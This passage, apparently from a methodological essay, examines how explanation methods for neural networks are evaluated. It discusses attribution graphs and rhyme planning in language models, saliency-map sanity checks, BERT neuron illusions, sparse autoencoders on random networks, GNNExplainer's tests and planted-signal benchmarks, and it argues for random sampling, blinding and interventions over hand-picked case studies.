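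In another case, the model completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to settle on a rhyme only at the end of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break led the model to write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". When the researchers tried the intervention across positions in the prompt, it had an effect only at the line break.

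Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about the limits of these cases. Their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems. They call the published cases existence proofs and a biased sample, and say that they did not preregister their hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. They still consider qualitative investigations the best judge of a method's value, just as a microscope's value depends on what people discover with it. This is reasonable if the purpose is discovery, but someone who wants to know how often to trust an attribution graph needs a count of how often such graphs are right.

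#### Follow-ups in 2026

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) counts how often the two-step path from the Dallas case appears in another model, Gemma-2-2B, which is small and open. It uses 100 questions of the same form, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Another language model grouped the features and found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. Suppressing this group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made that answer more likely. The two-step path is therefore common for this type of question in Gemma, which the single Dallas prompt could not have shown.

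Results on the couplet have been more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) divide planning into two parts in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or rhyme later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to that word or rhyme. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 985 opening lines. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme to the new one about 40% of the time. But the words in between did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so there was little sign of backward planning.

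*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the position sweep on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The intervention affected the rhyme when applied at or next to the last word before it, but not when applied at the line break. When the models had a whole line to write, adding a word's feature at the line break mostly made that word the first in the line. Finally, Jacopin replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for another rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

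These results don't refute the original case, and Jacopin calls them a boundary condition. The models are much smaller, and Jacopin had to search for features in a different way. Size seems to be part of the explanation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal values, and found that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break as models get larger. But Hanna and Ameisen warn that a probe can read information that the model never uses. The "rabbit" poem shows that a language model can prepare a rhyme in advance, but it took tests with hundreds of couplets on several models to learn that many models barely do this.

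### What a handful of cases says about frequency

Suppose a tester draws five cases at random, decides beforehand what counts as a success, and finds that an explainer succeeds on all five. If its true failure rate is *q*, the probability of this result is (1 − *q*)⁵. The highest failure rate that would still produce five successes at least 5% of the time is

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

At 95% confidence, five successes out of five are therefore compatible with an explainer that fails on 45% of cases. The same reasoning gives the chance that a random sample contains no example of a fault:

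| Random cases inspected | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures | Chance of missing a fault present in 20% of cases | Chance of missing a fault present in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | Almost zero | 37% |

About a fifth of the horse pictures had the source tag, so a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include a tagged one. If a fault affects one picture in a hundred, a reviewer needs to look at about 300 random pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

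Jacopin gives a bound of this kind. On each of two models, the intervention worked at the last position for all four prompts, and the 95% interval for the true share runs from 40% to 100%. (This interval allows for error in both directions, so it is slightly wider than the calculation above would give.)

Lindsey and colleagues also took one random sample, of 25 poems. They added features for "rabbit" or "green" in each poem, and the model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, they probably counted the two words separately, giving 35 successes out of 50. If the 50 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 55% to 82%. It is slightly unclear what counted as a success, because one line they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

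This arithmetic does not apply to hand-picked cases. If a method works on a quarter of prompts, five random prompts would all succeed about once in a thousand attempts. But a researcher who tries 20 prompts can expect about five successes and can publish only those. With enough attempts, even a method that nearly always fails will produce five successes. Patel and colleagues, for example, generated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, used a language model to choose ten for review, and found two interesting enough to present. They report all three numbers, so readers can see how rare such graphs were under their procedure. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of a quarter is better evidence of how often their method works than a dozen more successes would be, although it covers only the prompts they chose to try.

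## How inspection of examples misleads

The bank's analyst could check a suspicious postcode by changing it and running the model again. Many people skip that step and judge the explanation by how it looks. Suppose the loan model is faulty if it ever uses postcodes and sound otherwise. An explanation of one refusal can then arise in four ways, and in each case it can look sensible or strange.

| Model | Explanation | A sensible-looking top feature | A strange-looking top feature |
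|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | Bankruptcy, which the model used | Recent changes of address, a valid predictor the analyst didn't know about |
| Sound | Incorrect | Bankruptcy, though the model used missed payments | Postcode, which the model ignores |
| Faulty | Correct | Bankruptcy, because the postcode played no part in this refusal | Postcode, which the model used |
| Faulty | Incorrect | Bankruptcy, though the model used the postcode | The applicant's title, though the model used the postcode |

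Bankruptcy can top the list in all four rows, so the analyst can't tell from seeing it there which row she is in. Postcode appears in two rows, but she should retrain the model in one and stop using the explainer in the other.

A strange list is weaker evidence against the model the more often the explainer is wrong. Suppose the postcode affects 10 of 100 refusals, and an explainer lists it in 80% of the refusals it affected and 20% of the others. The postcode will appear in 8 lists where it mattered and 18 where it didn't, so a list that includes it is right about the postcode only 31% of the time. With rates of 95% and 5%, that would rise to 68%. The lists look the same in both cases, and looking at more of them would not reveal the error rates.

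The same ambiguity makes it easy to excuse an explainer. A researcher can present a sensible map as evidence that the explainer works and a strange one as the discovery of a fault in the model. A case study doesn't test the explainer if both results count in its favour.

### Randomising the model

One way to separate the explainer from the model is to change the model drastically and see whether the explanation changes too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on a large network trained on ImageNet photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

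"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, progressively from the output to the input, in 17 stages for the ImageNet network. It was also run by randomising one layer at a time and leaving the others unchanged. The second test trained new networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains what a normal network learned should look different for them.

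| Explainer | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, and became more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided Backprop | Hardly changed | Changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |

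Guided Backprop follows the gradient back through the network but discards negative values at each ReLU unit. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' maps hardly changed when the network's weights were random.

The object remains visible in gradient times input because the formula multiplies the gradient by the image itself. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, and the trained network's gradient is (2, −1, 3, −2). The products are (0, 0, 2.7, −2). With a random gradient of (−1, 3, −2, 1), they are (0, 0, −1.8, 1). Both maps highlight the last two pixels, though the signs have reversed. Many saliency maps show only absolute values, so the viewer would not see the reversal. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers,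 but much of the similarity remained when they took absolute values.

#### Why edges look like reasons

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. The output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backprop.

An untrained network's gradients can highlight edges in an image. For example, a row of pixels might have brightness 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. A small network with arbitrary weights computes 0.7 times each pixel minus 0.2 times the next one, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the rest. In the flat regions every result is positive, and each pixel's gradient is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. At the edge the result is 0.07 − 0.18 = −0.11. Replacing it with zero changes the gradients of the pixels on either side. The four inner pixels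 have gradients of 0.5, −0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, so the edge stands out. The researchers derived this effect for a one-layer network that scans an image with a three-by-three filter. They suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

In most photographs, the object that determines the label also has the most prominent edges. A viewer who knows that the network answered "bird" sees the outline of a bird in the explanation and takes it as the reason for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

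### Objections to the randomisation test

The randomization test assumes that a correct map of the trained network would differ from a correct map of the random one. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that whether this holds depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and a random network can still pass the digit's shape from layer to layer, so correct maps of both networks might highlight the digit. Their similarity would then not be evidence for or against the explainer.

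They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they pasted two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the espresso's group of five classes, never from the baboon's. They trained a network to 77% accuracy on such pairs. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both halves for a random network and for one without the extra training. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to a digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each.

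These results refute the claim that Guided Backprop's maps never depend on the model, which weakens the case against using it to debug models. Adebayo and several co-authors had repeated that case in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). But Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye and present a handful of examples, so their evidence has some of the weaknesses of inspecting examples. The choice of task also doesn't explain why the plain gradient's map changed and Guided Backprop's didn't on the same ImageNet photographs.

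#### How noise helps an explainer pass

Part of that difference may come from noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did worse than three gradient methods on the randomisation test, but much better than those methods when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured the fall in the network's output.

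They traced the conflict partly to the measure of similarity. The structural similarity index compares two maps patch by patch. Leaving out small constants and a term for average brightness, it is

similarity = 2 × covariance / (variance of map A + variance of map B)

If both maps have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, their similarity is 0.8. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is also about zero, which is an excellent result on this test. An explainer that returned new random noise each time would therefore pass easily. Gradients in ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps the plain gradient pass whether or not it describes the trained network well.

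Randomising the weights also changes the network less than one might expect. When Binder and colleagues randomised only the upper layers of an image network, the lower layers still responded weakly to smooth areas such as grass or the surface of a lake. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so a correct map should leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals tend to survive randomisation too. If one group of inputs to a unit is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and its total contribution under random weights is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

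Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. LRP's map barely changed, as a correct explainer's map should if the output has barely changed.

Most of these researchers had helped develop LRP, which does poorly on the randomisation test, and the blurring test they prefer has the usual weakness of tests that alter images. Neither point affects their argument about noise, which follows from the formula.

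#### What remains of the test

Binder and colleagues would keep randomisation as a yes-or-no check of whether an explanation responds to the model at all, but would not use it to rank the explainers that pass. Yona and Greenfeld also accept that an explainer used for debugging must depend on the model. Failing the check is informative if the tester has confirmed that the network's output changed and has reason to think that the correct map changed too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how the tester draws the random weights.

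Passing the randomisation test is much weaker evidence than failing it, though researchers still tend to overstate a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly after randomisation and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but noise would have changed just as much. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input and LRP so that the outline of the object disappears when the weights are random. This fixes the failure Adebayo and colleagues found, but maps that change more are not necessarily more correct.

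### Scoring maps against human outlines

Researchers sometimes try to make inspection objective by asking people to outline the relevant part of each image and measuring how much of the explanation map falls inside the outline. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such scores tend to reflect plausibility, meaning how well the map matches what people expect.

The score also depends on both the explainer's quality and the network's. Suppose a radiologist outlines the tumour in each X-ray, and we have a perfect explainer. One network takes 90% of its evidence from the tumour and another takes only 40%, with the rest coming from a small cross at the edge. The perfect explainer scores 0.9 on the first network and 0.4 on the second, and this difference comes entirely from the networks.

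On the second network, an explainer that ignored the model and put 80% of its map on the tumour would score higher than the perfect explainer. Testing more networks of the same kind wouldn't remove the error.

If testers had already shown that the explainer was correct, the same score could instead measure how far each network relies on the regions a radiologist considers relevant.

### A neuron with several meanings

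Inspection can also mislead when the explanation describes what one part of a model does. To find out what a neuron in a language model responds to, researchers often list the sentences that activate it most and look for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found clear support for an account of the neuron that was probably wrong.

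To see how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. A set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 neurons in the layer), or sentences picked at random. Two people judged every set.

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did |
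|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Both people saw a pattern far more often in the top sentences than in random ones, so the patterns were not just imagined. But random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that training gave a neuron a special meaning. Across the four text collections, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns.

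Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these misleading patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. It represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are often neighbours, and the observer attributes what they have in common to the neuron. Each collection of text occupies its own part of the space, so another collection has different sentences at the far end.

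Some directions had a stable meaning. For each neuron, the researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of cases. The researchers found a steady trend in 23% to 30% of cases within any single collection, but only 1.9% of cases had one in all four collections. If the collections were independent, chance would produce that about once in 13 million cases, so some of these trends are real, though they are much rarer than the patterns people see in top sentences.

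### Readable features from untrained networks

Researchers who study language models now mostly inspect learned features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of features, so that adding up a few of them approximates each internal state of the language model. Since there may be tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have another language model read the passages that activate each feature most and write a description. They then use a further prompt to test how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

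Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation idea to this procedure. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random code.

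The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions did worse. This fits an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, which Heap and colleagues cite. In that study, such scores did distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may well be correct. A random network treats the same word in a similar way each time, so a feature can respond to the word "river", and the description "the word river" will then predict its activity well. But this feature reflects the input, not anything the network learned. The researchers also measured how many distinct words or word fragments activate each feature, which separated the trained networks from the random ones when the scores could not. Features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, while most features in random networks stayed tied to one or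 a few.

The result from Heap and colleagues undermines the inference from "this feature has a clear description" to "the model learned this concept", but not cases in which researchers also change the feature and observe a predicted effect on the output. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They first released the paper as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new title emphasizes the metrics.

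#### Randomising the autoencoder

A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), left the language model unchanged and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. It mainly used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. In one version, the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting points. This autoencoder's features got an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

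The directions in this version are only partly random. Each could change during training as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For example, adding 0.8 times the starting direction to 0.6 times a perpendicular learned direction gives a direction that meets this limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the learned one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The autoencoder could therefore still learn a lot, and its encoder was unrestricted.

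A stricter version fixed the encoder's directions at random and let the autoencoder learn only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This share is well below the normal autoencoder's, and it is a fairer estimate of how often a feature can be readable without having learned when it should be active.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

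### Choosing and judging the examples

Even a researcher who discards no images can select favourable evidence by choosing which explanation maps to show. Suppose she tries four explainers on a photograph, with three reference images and two ways of displaying the result, producing 24 maps. If each map had an independent 10% chance of looking convincing by luck, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. The real figure would be lower because maps of the same photograph resemble one another, but a reader who sees only one map cannot tell how many others she tried. The choice of display alone can determine the conclusion, as it did with the signs in the randomised maps.

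A researcher could prevent this by fixing the explainer, its settings and the display first, then drawing images at random and showing every one. Random sampling also lets the researcher estimate how often the explainer fails, though an estimate from a handful of images is very imprecise.

A random sample represents only the collection it comes from. Choosing neurons at random did not prevent the illusion in BERT, because each set of top sentences came from a single collection. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several collections. It also helps to look beyond the top examples. Korznikov and colleagues scored each description on 50 passages that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that did not. Among the best-scoring features from their restricted autoencoders, they found clear themes such as kindness and measurement, so hand-picked features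 would look impressive whether or not the autoencoder was restricted.

Blinding, which means hiding from the judges where each example came from, guards against the effect of their expectations. In the BERT study, a judge working alone saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets, averaged over the two judges. Without those sets for comparison, every such pattern would have counted as a discovery. The blinding was incomplete, because the judges knew which collection the sentences came from and could have looked for the themes they expected there. They also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from about 0.6 per set for one judge to 1.6 for another.

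A similar trial would be easy to run on saliency maps. The researcher could show a judge 20 pairs of maps, one from the trained network and one from a randomised copy, and ask which came from the trained network. Guessing would produce 15 or more correct answers about 2% of the time. A judge who does no better than guessing has no grounds for approving the explainer based on its maps, however convincing they look. Even a judge who does better might only have noticed that one set of maps was noisier, so the researcher would still have to change the highlighted pixels to learn whether the network uses them.

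## How papers combine measurement and case studies

Researchers who introduce an explainer often test it twice. They measure its accuracy on synthetic data, where they know the correct explanation, and then show a few sensible-looking explanations of real data. GNNExplainer, from 2019, is a good example to examine because many later papers on graphs copied the design of its tests.

### GNNExplainer's two tests

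Ying and colleagues measured accuracy on the four planted-motif datasets described earlier and compared GNNExplainer with two alternatives. GRAD scores each edge by the gradient of the GNN's loss, the error that training tries to reduce. ATT uses the attention weights of a graph attention network (GAT).

The gains mentioned earlier, 17.1% on average and up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid, are relative. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, list ROC areas that reproduce them:

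| Dataset | GNNExplainer | GRAD | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.882 | 0.815 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.750 | 0.739 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.612 | 0.667 |

On Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer scored 0.875 and GRAD scored 0.612, a relative gain of 43.0%. The gain over ATT, the better of the two alternatives on that dataset, was 31%. The average of all eight relative gains is 17.1%. On both BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, GNNExplainer led GRAD by only 0.043.

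The comparison with ATT also involves two different networks. ATT works only on attention networks, so Ying and colleagues trained a separate GAT for it, and ATT may have scored lower because the GAT relied less on the motifs. The comparison with GRAD is cleaner because both methods explained the same GNN, but there was only one GNN per dataset. This comparison supports the claim that GNNExplainer, when given the size of the motif, ranked the motif's edges higher than GRAD did on these four GNNs. That ranking is evidence of correctness only if the GNNs used the whole motifs.

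The second test used real data, including the Mutagenicity dataset of 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a species of *Salmonella*. Ying and colleagues call this dataset MUTAG, and many of its molecules have no nitro group. In one example, GNNExplainer highlighted a carbon ring and the groups NH₂ and NO₂. The researchers write that it "correctly identifies" these features, but this only means that the explanation agrees with chemists, who associate them with mutations, since nobody had established which features the GNN used.

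The other dataset has 2,000 Reddit threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges. In question-and-answer threads, GNNExplainer highlighted two or three users connected to many others, which Ying and colleagues say makes sense because a few experts answer most of the questions. But they limited explanations of real graphs to a size of ten. If one user has a hundred connections, almost any ten edges around that user form a star. The explanation could therefore reflect the thread's shape and the size limit more than what the GNN used to make its prediction.

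Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published Ying and colleagues' paper, raised similar concerns. One asked where the ground truth came from and how the researchers knew that the size limit wasn't shaping the explanations. Another wanted quantitative results on the real datasets. A third objected that the researchers had hand-picked the threshold for dropping low-scoring edges.

The reviewer who asked about the size limit also noted that the paper recommends GNNExplainer for analysing wrong predictions but includes no such example. Such examples would have been especially useful because they separate the features the model used from the correct ones. If a GNN classifies a harmless molecule as mutagenic, an explainer cannot succeed just by highlighting features that make molecules mutagenic.

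### How later papers repeated the design

Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer on the same four synthetic datasets, on BA-2Motifs and on the molecules. They chose one example from each dataset and printed these examples in the same table as the scores.

Ying and colleagues counted the carbon ring as a success for GNNExplainer, but Luo and colleagues counted it as a mistake because carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and harmless molecules. A ring alone therefore does little to separate the classes in the data, but the GNN might still use it, for example by checking whether a nitro group is attached to one.

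Luo and colleagues then used the chemistry as ground truth, treating NH₂ and NO₂ as the correct explanation for every mutagenic molecule. They left out the harmless molecules, which have no obvious motif. PGExplainer had an area under the ROC curve of 0.873, GRAD 0.783, ATT 0.765 and GNNExplainer 0.727. GNNExplainer thus scored below GRAD and ATT, which it had beaten on every dataset in the table above. The scores are consistent with GNNExplainer being less accurate on molecules, but also with the GNN using carbon rings and GNNExplainer reporting this correctly.

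In 2023, Zhao used the same two groups as the ground truth, reasoning that a well-trained GNN should follow the predefined explanations. A modified PGExplainer scored 0.959, and the original scored 0.837. Zhao copied the scores for GRAD, ATT and two other methods from earlier papers, so those scores are for explanations of other researchers' GNNs.

Some later papers changed how examples are selected or how explanations are scored. *Global explanation supervision for Graph Neural Networks* shows random examples instead of chosen ones, including brain-connection graphs from three people. Random selection removes one source of bias, but three people are too few to show how often the explanations fail. *Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* uses importance values calculated by an algorithm as a "proxy ground truth" for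 scoring explanations of real molecules. This replaces selected pictures with a measurement, but the tester still has to show that the proxy matches what the GNN uses.

### The gap in the inference

The two tests invite the following argument:

1. The explainer is accurate on synthetic data.
2. Its explanations of real data are plausible.
3. Therefore, its explanations of real data are correct.

Passing a simple test with known ground truth doesn't show that an explainer is reliable, because it may fail on a harder test. Plausible explanations in a case study don't show this either, because a plausible explanation can be false. Even the two results together aren't enough, because an explainer could pass the simple test and still give plausible but false explanations in the case study.

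An explainer could do well on both the measurement and the case study without using the GNN at all. It could find the small subgraphs that are more common in one class than in the other and highlight them wherever they occur. On BA-2Motifs, it would highlight the houses and cycles that were planted as the ground truth. On the molecules, it would highlight many nitro groups, which chemists would find plausible. But it would give the same explanations for every GNN trained on the data, and they would be wrong for any GNN that relied on something else.

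A plausible example can count against an explainer. Suppose a GNN relies on the nitro group in 60% of the mutagenic molecules that contain one. A correct explainer highlights the group in that 60%, while an explainer that ignores the GNN highlights it in all of them. If a molecule drawn at random from these molecules has its nitro group highlighted, the evidence favours the second explainer by five to three. If the researcher chose the molecule, the example doesn't help us tell the explainers apart, because either could easily supply one.

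### What a highlighted nitro group shows

According to *Bacterial mutagenicity test data*, a nitro group attached to an aromatic ring is a standard warning sign of mutagenicity, because bacterial enzymes can convert it into a compound that causes mutations. But nitrobenzene, the simplest such molecule, is not mutagenic, and neither were five of the nine nitrobenzenes tested in that study.

Small changes elsewhere in the molecule can also change the label. *Recent Advances of DprE1 Inhibitors against Mycobacterium tuberculosis* describes a family of potential tuberculosis drugs that tested positive in the Ames test, the usual bacterial test for mutations. When chemists added a methyl group next to the nitro group, the new compounds tested negative. They still contained the nitro group, so the nitro group alone does not determine the label.

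Even if the label depended on the nitro group, a GNN could predict it by counting oxygen atoms, of which a nitro group has two. A correct explanation of that GNN would highlight two of the group's three atoms, and a chemist would probably read this as "nitro group". We could test for this by replacing the group with a carboxylic acid group, which also has two oxygen atoms, and running the GNN again. If the GNN only counts oxygen atoms, its output will not change.

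### Planting a signal in real data

Researchers can bring measurement closer to case studies by planting a known answer in real data, so that the explainer is tested on realistic inputs. It is hard to make sure that the model uses the planted signal, because real data contains many other signals it could use instead.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by first making the original signals useless. They keep each image's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. A network that relies only on the original image then has an expected accuracy of at most

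max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5, this is 50%. They then alter every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others unchanged. A network with 95% accuracy must be using the alteration.

Earlier datasets lacked this safeguard. One by Adebayo and colleagues always paired dogs with one type of background and birds with another, and treated the background as the correct explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on that data, it was highly accurate when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal. They make a related objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), the source of the earlier test with pasted dogs. If the scene always matches the label, a network can ignore a pasted object that is only correlated with the label.

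Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, using five kinds of image alteration, and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. They scored explainers by the share of importance each assigned to the altered region. SHAP scored highest, averaging 69%. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform map would score about 40%, and SHAP was about halfway from that baseline to a perfect score. The score may slightly understate SHAP's accuracy, because a network could detect a change in brightness by comparing the region with the pixels around it.

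The correct region must also include places where an alteration is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could recognise a negative image by its blank top edge, so a correct map might highlight that edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region where an alteration could occur as part of the correct region. Explainers often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

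They also planted signals in beer reviews by replacing every article with "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and were the only clue to the label, but they received just 8.6% of a trained model's attention. In a second version, only the articles in the first half of each review were informative. One model put all its attention on those words and would have made an excellent case study, but it was unusual. Over 11 training runs, the informative articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

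Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model, which involves training a copy that must use a known feature and checking that the explainer finds it. Success shows that the explainer can detect that kind of feature in realistic data, but the real model may rely on a different kind. None of the explainers was consistently good at finding inconspicuous alterations, which are the ones people most need help with.

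#### Photographs with captions

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept such as "striped" influences a network's output for a class. To test TCAV, the researchers wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks with different levels of caption noise. At 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word.

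A network could learn to use the photograph, the caption or both, so the researchers tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it had relied on the photograph. TCAV's results closely matched this measurement. For cabs, every network relied more on the photograph than on the caption. For cucumbers, which one a network relied on more depended on the amount of noise in the captions.

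They call this an approximate ground truth, and the caution is justified because a network that does well without captions can recognise the photograph but might still follow the caption when one is present. Showing it a cab with the caption "zebra" would directly test whether it does.

The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps from two networks, one trained on perfect captions and one on random captions, and asked whether the photograph or the caption mattered more to each network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The random captions contained no information about the label, so the photograph was almost certainly the right answer for the network trained on them.

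### Varying a planted bias

Another approach is to change what the model relies on and see whether the explanations change too, as Zhao did with the clean and biased versions of MixMotif. The label is the type of motif (a cycle, a house or a grid), and a setting called γ controls how strongly each type prefers one base graph. A cycle, for example, is attached to a tree with probability

2γ/3 + 1/3

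The clean version has γ = 0 and the biased version has γ = 0.7, which gives the preferred base a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The table shows how accurately two GNNs classified the graphs, and how well explanations of each GNN matched the motifs. "Aligned" is Zhao's modified PGExplainer, which looks for subgraphs that produce internal values similar to those of the whole graph.

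| GNN trained on | Accuracy, γ = 0 | Accuracy, γ = 0.7 | ROC area, PGExplainer | ROC area, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.711 | 0.795 |
| γ = 0.7 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 0.748 | 0.266 |

The second GNN lost accuracy when the bases stopped predicting the motifs, so Zhao concludes that it had partly relied on the bases. PGExplainer's explanations matched the motifs almost as closely as before, while the aligned version's matched them much less. This is good evidence that the aligned version responds to differences between GNNs that PGExplainer misses.

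It is weaker evidence that the new explanations are correct. A ROC area of 0.266 means that the explainer usually ranked edges outside the motif above those inside it. But a GNN that used only the base would be right about a third of the time when γ = 0. This GNN was right 76.5% of the time, so it must still have used the motifs a good deal.

The accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the description of the dataset. No combination of motif and base is more than 3.3 times as common with γ = 0 as with γ = 0.7. The error rate was 0.6% on the biased graphs, so it should have been at most about 2% on the unbiased ones, but it was 23.5%. With about 900 test graphs, chance can't explain a difference that large, so the two sets probably differed in some other way too.

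The tester could measure the base's effect directly by keeping each motif, swapping the base underneath it, and counting how often the GNN's answer changed. The tester could repeat this with several GNNs trained at different values of γ, then check whether the explanations give the base more importance in the GNNs whose answers change more often.

### Counting how often a prediction holds

A researcher can also start with a case study and test how far it generalises. She predicts what an intervention should do if the explanation is correct, tries it on many new inputs, and reports how often the prediction holds, along with the result of a control.

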